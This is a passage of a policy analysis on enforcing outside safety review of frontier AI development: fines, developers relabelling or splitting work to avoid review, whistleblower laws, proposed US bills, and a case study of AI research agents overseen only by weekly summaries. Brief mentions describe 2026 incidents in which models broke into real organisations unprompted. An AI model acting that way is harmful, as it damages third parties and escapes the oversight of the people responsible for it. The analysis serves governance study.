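The expected fine is less than a third of the company's gain. To deter the company without raising the fine, the Commission would need an 83% chance of catching it. Without a better chance of catching it, the Commission would need a fine of $5 billion, or 10% of the company's revenue.

But if the company is willing to launch in Europe later than elsewhere, skipping the assessment would bring forward only its European sales. If those are a fifth of the total, the gain is $250 million, and the expected fine is large enough to deter the company. So the EU's fine, which is based on worldwide turnover, may work reasonably well against a company willing to stagger its launches, but poorly against one that releases everywhere at once.

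The laboratory could lose five times its annual federal income, while the company could lose 3% of its annual revenue. A fine of five years' revenue would be $250 billion, which would probably destroy the company, and regulators would be unlikely to impose it. Taking away the profit from the early release and adding a fine would be more practical. The Commission's power to withdraw a model adds to the threat, especially if customers might move to a competitor and not come back.

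American state penalties are far smaller. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which this company would earn in about ten minutes. New York's RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These laws may still deter evasion through publicity and lawsuits, but the fines would hardly affect a launch decision.

Shareholders ultimately pay a company's fine, whereas prison punishes the person responsible, as it did He Jiankui. A law could require a named executive to certify that a model has passed its assessment, and make that executive personally liable for a deliberate lie. Under the 2026 biology policy, an official at each institution already certifies, under penalty of law, that applications are truthful.

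### Routes open to AI developers

A developer could try to split a large project so that no part of it reaches a review threshold. It might divide the training among several subsidiaries, or train a model just below the limit and count later improvements separately. There appears to be no documented case of a developer doing this to avoid a safety rule. SB 53 makes it harder by counting later fine-tuning toward a model's training computation, and by including the revenue of affiliated companies in the test for whether a developer counts as large.

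An easier way to evade oversight is to relabel the work. If a company reviews only research projects, a team could avoid review by calling an experiment product engineering. Under the EU's rules, a company might instead call product work research, because research before release may be exempt. No public evidence shows a company doing either, but labels have already affected what developers publish. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, saying the release was experimental, although the public could use the model. It published a report some weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Both companies stated their reasons openly, so these cases are better described as disagreements about which releases need a report than as evasion. A rule based on who can use a model and what it can do would leave less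 room for such disagreements.

Training a model abroad would do little to avoid the AI Act, which applies to models on the European market wherever they were trained. It could help a company keep a model for its own use or avoid a future law on training itself. This is also only a possibility, but companies have moved training to avoid other restrictions. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives so their company could train a model on American chips it could not easily get in China. If the data for a large training run fits in a few suitcases, a national limit on training will need the cooperation of countries with large data centres.

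### Protection for whistleblowers

Outsiders would struggle to notice a split project or a misleading label, but the engineers who did the work would know. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

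However, these protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A programmer on a product team who discovered a hidden training run might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct but may not protect reports of a danger that breaks no rule. Contractors are also left out, even though outside firms build and run some of the most dangerous tests.

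The EU's whistleblower directive, which has applied to violations of the AI Act since August 2, 2026, covers more people, protecting contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. The European AI Office has had a secure reporting channel since November 2025. But the directive protects only people who report breaches of the law, so an engineer worried about a lawful but reckless experiment would be better off under SB 53. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors who report either breaches of the law or lawful but dangerous conduct.

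Employees also need to know that they can speak without losing money, since protection from dismissal does not help those who have already left. In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the condition and released former employees from it.

Unlike the False Claims Act, none of these AI laws pays whistleblowers a share of the fine. A reward would probably bring in more reports, including some false ones, but it could not make up for a small penalty. If the AI company in the example also faced an independent 50% chance that an employee would report the skipped assessment, the total chance of exposure would rise from 25% to 62.5%, and the expected fine to about $940 million. The company would still gain about $310 million on average by skipping the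 assessment.

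## Which institution should review at which stage

If a fine is too small to make a company accept a review, the reviewer needs the power to stop the work. But institutions with that power often know too little about a project, and the people who know it best usually want it to go ahead. A review system therefore has to combine several institutions, and the best combination changes as the project proceeds.

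### Seven criteria

A good reviewer has:

- expertise, meaning enough knowledge to recognise a dangerous plan, result or model;
- access to the work itself, including records that the team would rather not show;
- independence, with no money, career or political advantage at stake in the decision;
- speed, so that the answer arrives before the work has moved on;
- power to stop work against the wishes of the people doing it;
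- reach over private work, which no government pays for;
- accountability, so that someone else can check a decision even when the evidence is secret.

The table scores five kinds of reviewer on frontier AI work, from 1 (weak) to 3 (strong). A single number applies to all three stages, while three numbers apply to proposal, conduct and release, in that order. The scores are rough judgements based on the record in biology and AI. They assume a regulator with statutory powers whose decisions companies can challenge in court, which the United States does not yet have for AI.

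| | In-house board | Public funder | National advisory board | Licensing regulator | Hired auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Access | 3 | 2, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 2 | 2, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 2 |
| Independence | 2, 1, 1 | 3 | 3 | 3, 3, 2 | 2 |
| Speed | 3 | 2, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 2 | 2 |
| Power to stop work | 2 | 3, 2, 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Reach over private work | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
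| Accountability | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

An in-house board becomes less independent once work begins, because by then the company has spent money and may have promised customers a release date. Executives can overrule the board, and a careless company can appoint a weak one or none. Outsiders rarely see the evidence behind the board's decisions.

A public funder is close to ideal at the proposal stage for projects it pays for, but it can do nothing about a company that takes no grants. Its total score at that stage, 15 out of 21 and one point below the in-house board's, is therefore misleading. A funder's influence also shrinks after the proposal stage. NIH could suspend EcoHealth's grant but could not obtain the Wuhan notebooks, and by the time of publication a funder can do little except threaten future grants.

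A national advisory board such as the ITPRB has no stake in the projects it reviews, but it depends on referrals. A 90-day review is also too slow for an experiment already under way. A company usually hires an auditor after it has settled the plan, and the contract may keep the findings confidential.

The regulator is the only reviewer in the table that can reliably stop private work. Its independence is most doubtful at release, when a popular product attracts the most political attention. It is slowest during the research, because an official in another city may hear about a dangerous result weeks late.

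These scores suggest that a regulator should review at every stage, with help from other institutions. At the proposal stage, the in-house board could write the risk assessment, and the regulator could have a short, fixed period to object. During the work, officials stationed at the company would learn of problems much sooner than officials in a distant office. Before release, auditors could add hours of testing that government staff could not supply, while the regulator kept the final decision.

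### Decisions based on secret evidence

Some evidence about a frontier model will be secret because it would help an attacker or reveal how the government gathers intelligence. A company cannot respond to evidence it has not seen, and the public cannot tell whether a decision based on it is sound or political.

American courts have dealt with a similar problem in foreign investment. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company owned by Chinese nationals, to sell four wind-farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. A federal appeals court ruled in 2014 that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence against it and let it reply before the president decided. The court did not require the government to disclose classified evidence.

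A law on AI could adopt the same rule and also let someone outside the agency examine the classified part. A judge could read it in private, or a security-cleared lawyer could argue for the company without telling the company the details. This would be a poor substitute for open argument, because a lawyer who cannot consult the company's engineers may miss a technical mistake, but an outsider would at least have looked for weak evidence. The agency could also publish how many models it had delayed, for how long and on what general grounds, without giving attackers much help.

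### Applying the DURC rules to AI

Several scholars have proposed extending the review of dual-use research of concern (DURC) to AI. In 2023, Alexei Grinbaum and Laurynas Adomaitis argued that the DURC criteria could be redefined for large language models, which they thought would also make the public more aware of the technology's effects. In 2024, Andreas Brenneis argued that research ethics committees should examine the dual-use risks of AI projects early, and recommended using checklists and registering studies in advance. The proposals of Pannu and colleagues cover only biological AI models.

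If the 2014 policy were applied directly to AI research, the lead researcher would tell a committee whether the project could produce any of several listed effects, such as giving a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. If it could, the plan for reducing the risk might restrict who could use the model or what the team published.

Much of this would suit university research, where grants fund the work and few projects are dangerous, but it would work less well at a frontier developer. The DURC trigger is useful in biology because it selects a few projects out of very many, whereas almost every new frontier model could have at least one of the listed effects. The committee would then review nearly everything, and the most useful part of the procedure would be the risk plan. A frontier company also has no public funder to approve that plan, so a regulator would have to do it.

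*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes AI hazard levels modelled on the four biosafety levels and on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities. Federal agencies would set the levels and the safeguards each requires, and publish them within six months. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would test them against real incidents.

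Anthropic's 2023 framework borrowed the idea of biosafety levels, but the company defined the levels itself. Levels set by government would give all developers the same rules. They would still be harder to apply than biosafety levels, because nobody can test a model before it exists. A sensible rule would assign a provisional level based on the training plan, set it slightly too high, and lower it if tests on the partly trained model justify that.

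Under the same proposal, independent examiners would work inside AI companies. The precedents are examiners in banks and nuclear plants, and the Pentagon's contract-management staff, who monitor production in its suppliers' factories. These are better models for frontier AI than a university biosafety committee, because the examiners work on site but are not employed by the company they oversee.

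### Three bills for a new regulator

Three bills before Congress, compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), would create the kind of regulator assumed in the table. Each would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, have it set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
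|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer | Senator Adam Schiff | Representative Lori Trahan |
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Main check | Tests before internal or external deployment | Government approval before release | Outside verification, with no binding federal safety standards |

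The SAFE AI Act's sponsors published an outline on November 19 and the draft text on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. The bill has not been formally introduced, but it is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties, Maloy being the one Republican. It would include civil penalties, incident reporting, due process for companies and emergency authority to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger, according to the announcement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

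Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable if a model harmed outsiders through actions nobody intended. This liability would matter after the break-ins of 2026, because the companies had not told their models to attack real organisations.

The SAFE AI Act is the first bill to deal directly with the pace of AI development. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, could require a company to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the resources used to develop them. It could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

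A limit on resources would be easier to enforce than one on capabilities, since inspectors can count processors but may disagree about how to measure ability. However, it could miss much of the progress. Suppose CAISI wanted a company's effective computing power, which combines hardware with the efficiency of training methods, to grow no more than fourfold in a year. If better methods alone tripled it, the company could increase its hardware by only a third. If AI agents then found methods that gave a tenfold gain, the company would exceed the limit without buying more processors. CAISI would therefore need to monitor the research as well as the hardware, which is a good reason to have evaluators on site.

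The draft's biggest weakness is its timetable. The power to issue emergency halting orders would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months.

Senator Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. The act would create a full licensing system, requiring companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this as making the Trump administration's current approach official. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, published in September 2026, Schiff had called independent monitors inside the companies one of the most promising suggestions he had heard.

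The FRONTIER Act has the longest history. It began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft. On July 23, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part on frontier oversight as a separate bill, with four cosponsors from both parties, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. The July version grouped developers into tiers, required annual audits and gave the government some emergency authority. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Obernolte's office, one cosponsor praised its uniform standards as an alternative to separate rules in fifty states. Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte has not signed on to it.

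This differs markedly from September, when Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would have overridden state AI laws. Their draft would have required developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and let the government block certain unsafe models. Companies could have challenged a block in federal court. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. The senators had not published any text by mid-September.

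The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any of these bills that has not passed by then will lapse. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text, but the committees will have to start over.

### Bans, permits and emergency powers

Other bills would give the government a narrower role or a much larger one. The Ban Superintelligence Act, which would give it a much larger one, would permanently prohibit artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry. Senator Bernie Sanders presented the bill on September 23 (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). A ban needs a definition of superintelligence that someone can apply before it exists, and biologists face the same difficulty with mirror life.

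A permit system, such as the one in H.R. 10538 for advanced AI work, moves the decision to the proposal stage, and the work is illegal until the company persuades the government to allow it. Since there is little evidence at that stage, permits would work best if the first covered only a small-scale trial and the company had to show results to get the next.

A narrower proposal, a bipartisan bill from Representative Ted Lieu, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). This power is useful only if the department learns of the emergency in time. Nobody noticed Anthropic's testing incidents until they were over, so an emergency order would have come too late for any of them.

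In September, opponents blocked a Senate bill to create an AI Safety Board with 45 days' access to models. An older bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), would set up a federal testing programme. Its stated purpose is to give Congress test results on which to base later rules. Testing before writing rules makes sense for a new technology, but Congress could already base rules on the several incidents the companies produced in 2026, without waiting for a programme.

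### Slow reviews and scarce experts

The most common practical objection to outside review is that it would take too long. How much a delay matters depends on what the company is allowed to do while it waits. Suppose a company produces four models a year and each has to wait 30 days for review. If the company can use each model internally during that time, it can start on the next one immediately, so each release comes 30 days late but the delays do not accumulate.

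The SAFE AI Act would also require tests before internal deployment, so a company could not make full use of a new model until the tests were over. If each model helps to build the next, these delays accumulate, and four waits of 30 days would add up to 120 days. Evaluators who already work at the company could do most of their testing during training. If that cut each wait to five days, the total would be 20 days. The case for stationing evaluators inside companies is therefore strongest under a law that also covers internal use.

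The second shortage is of experts. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on one proposed system, points out that a requirement for government review is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with every frontier release. But there are only about five frontier laboratories. In a hypothetical case, if each produced six important models a year and ten specialists spent four weeks reviewing each model, the 30 reviews would take 1,200 person-weeks, a year's work for about 27 full-time staff. Separate tests before internal deployment might roughly double the staff needed, to 53.

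A government can hire 53 people, though AI companies can pay them far more. Congress could fund higher salaries by charging the developers a fee, as it already charges drug companies to pay for FDA reviews. It would also need to bar examiners from going straight to jobs at companies they have been examining.

The alternative is to rely on private verifiers, as the MONITOR and FRONTIER bills do. Private firms can pay more and grow faster, and having many of them would help if many more companies began to train frontier models. For now, though, the institute thinks government assessment could be faster and more independent. It would also not require building a new industry first.

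If Congress chooses private verifiers, someone other than the company should select them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) observes that safety claims about AI still depend entirely on tests that companies run themselves or on outside firms they select. It proposes a central body to accredit and fund the evaluators. This would resemble the central fund in the Gujarat pollution audit experiment.

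### Capture by companies or politicians

A regulator can come to serve the companies it is supposed to control. It may depend on them for information and staff, and large companies can afford to help write the rules. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is now. Within four days of the leak, Anthropic promised to revise the bill, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

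Company support alone does not show that a bill is weak. OpenAI has backed independent audits like those the FRONTIER Act requires, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A responsible company might want such a law because it would bind less careful competitors, and an established company might want it because start-ups would find the audits harder to afford. The bill's terms, especially who sets the standards, are better evidence than its list of supporters. In a joint letter to the Senate in September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked for government-set standards and mandatory independent audits.

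Exempting small companies would protect start-ups, but the exemption's reach depends on how the law measures size. The Great American AI Act draft covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell could train a very capable model and stay below that threshold. The July version of the FRONTIER Act instead measured size by spending on AI research and development, which would cover such a laboratory and still exempt most start-ups.

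Political capture is at least as serious a worry after the Commerce Department's unexplained action against Anthropic in June 2026. The SAFE AI Act would let the Secretary of Commerce block a release, and a president could abuse that power.

Critics of the bill could reasonably ask for a regulator whose leaders serve fixed terms. But it would be odd to reject all three bills for giving the government power to block models, since it used such a power in June without any of them. A statute could at least list the permitted reasons for blocking a model, require a written decision and let a court reverse it. Courts are slow, so a temporary order should also expire after a few weeks unless the regulator can justify it to a judge.

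### Competitors abroad

The last common objection is that strict review would help foreign developers, who would not have to wait. This objection is weakest against a short review before release, which delays sales but hardly slows research. It is much stronger against the SAFE AI Act's limits on growth, because a company that obeyed them could fall further behind each month.

Many people in the industry accept that the pace of AI development may need limits. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. These tools would include ways to check that other countries were complying. CAISI could use its powers over growth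 sparingly until those checks exist and reserve strict limits for a company whose own tests showed that it was losing control.

Foreign competition is also a reason for some kinds of review. A stolen model helps a foreign competitor far more than a 30-day delay does, and examiners inside a company could check how well it protects its weights.

### One project under each set of rules

Suppose a large American company decides in January 2027 to build AI agents that do AI research. The agents would propose experiments, write the code, run it and use the results to improve the company's next model. A person would read a summary once a week. The company expects to train the agents for three months and use them internally for six, and has not decided whether to sell them.

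Under current rules, no outside body has to approve the plan. The company's own safety group would review it if the company's safety framework calls for that. OpenAI's April 2025 framework, for example, tracks AI self-improvement as a risk. A model that could fully automate AI research would reach the "Critical" level, which calls for a halt, but the company decides whether its agents have reached that level.

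State laws would give officials some information. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's emergency office might get three of the company's summaries of internal risks during the nine-month project, but it could not order the company to stop.

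Under the September accord, the company should also have an internal team, an external auditor and a board committee by the time training has started. The directors could stop the project, but the auditor could only report on it. California would probably not require the company to report a break-in like those of 2026.

The federal government might hear nothing. Under Executive Order 14409, the company could offer the agents for testing, and would have some reason to if the agents were also good at hacking. The Commerce Department could send another export-control letter, but that would be less effective than it was in June, because the company knows its employees' nationalities and could let the Americans keep working.

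The EU's notification rule would apply if the company planned to sell a large enough model there, but it is less clear how far the AI Act covers a model a company keeps for itself. If the company never sells the agents, most release checks will never apply, and outsiders may see only the improved model the agents helped build.

The SAFE AI Act would change this case the most. Evaluators working at the company could learn of the plan early, and would test the agents before the staff started using them. CAISI could limit the agents' computing power and require a person to approve each experiment, since a weekly summary would hardly count as meaningful oversight. But if Congress passed the bill in June 2027, most of these rules would begin in December 2028, more than a year after the project had ended. Until then, only the emergency power would apply, and the Commerce Secretary would have to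 find out about the danger some other way.

Under the MONITOR Act, an independent verifier would test the agents and the government would decide whether to license them for release. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the licence applies to releasing a model, so a company might need no approval to use the agents internally for six months. In that case, it would have their main benefit before it applied for a licence.

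The FRONTIER Act would also bring in an independent verifier. The opening lines of the original bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act*, describe its purpose as federal oversight of both development and deployment, so it was not limited to products on sale. If the revised version still uses annual audits, however, the whole nine-month project could fall between two of them. The government could block the agents if it judged them dangerous, but it would have no binding federal standard for making that judgment.

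| Rules | First outsider likely to see the project | When | Who outside the company could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force now | The company's auditor, or California's emergency office through a summary | During training or internal use | Nobody directly, though the Commerce Department could restrict foreign users |
| SAFE AI Act, once fully in force | Government evaluators | Before internal use at the latest | CAISI through its limits, and the Commerce Secretary |
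| MONITOR Act | An independent verifier | Before release, if there is one | The new regulator, by refusing a licence |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | An independent verifier | At the next audit | The government, if it finds the agents dangerous |
| H.R. 10538 | The office that issues permits | Before work begins | The same office, by refusing a permit |

The Ban Superintelligence Act would forbid the project only if the agents, or the model they were building, met the Act's definition of superintelligence. The company would presumably say that neither did. The failed AI Safety Board bill would have provided 45 days' access, which was long enough to test the agents, but they might already have been in use for six months before the tests.

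Two smaller proposals directly address this kind of project. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have CAISI track how well AI systems can research and develop later AI models without human help. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants companies to disclose how they use AI to build new models, according to *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Neither would stop the project, but both would make the government more likely to learn of it before seeing the results.

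Disclosure would also take much less time to set up than a team of evaluators. Congress could amend the SAFE AI Act to require companies to report large automated research projects to CAISI from the day the law took effect. The Commerce Secretary would then know which projects to examine during the 18 months when the emergency power was almost the only one available.
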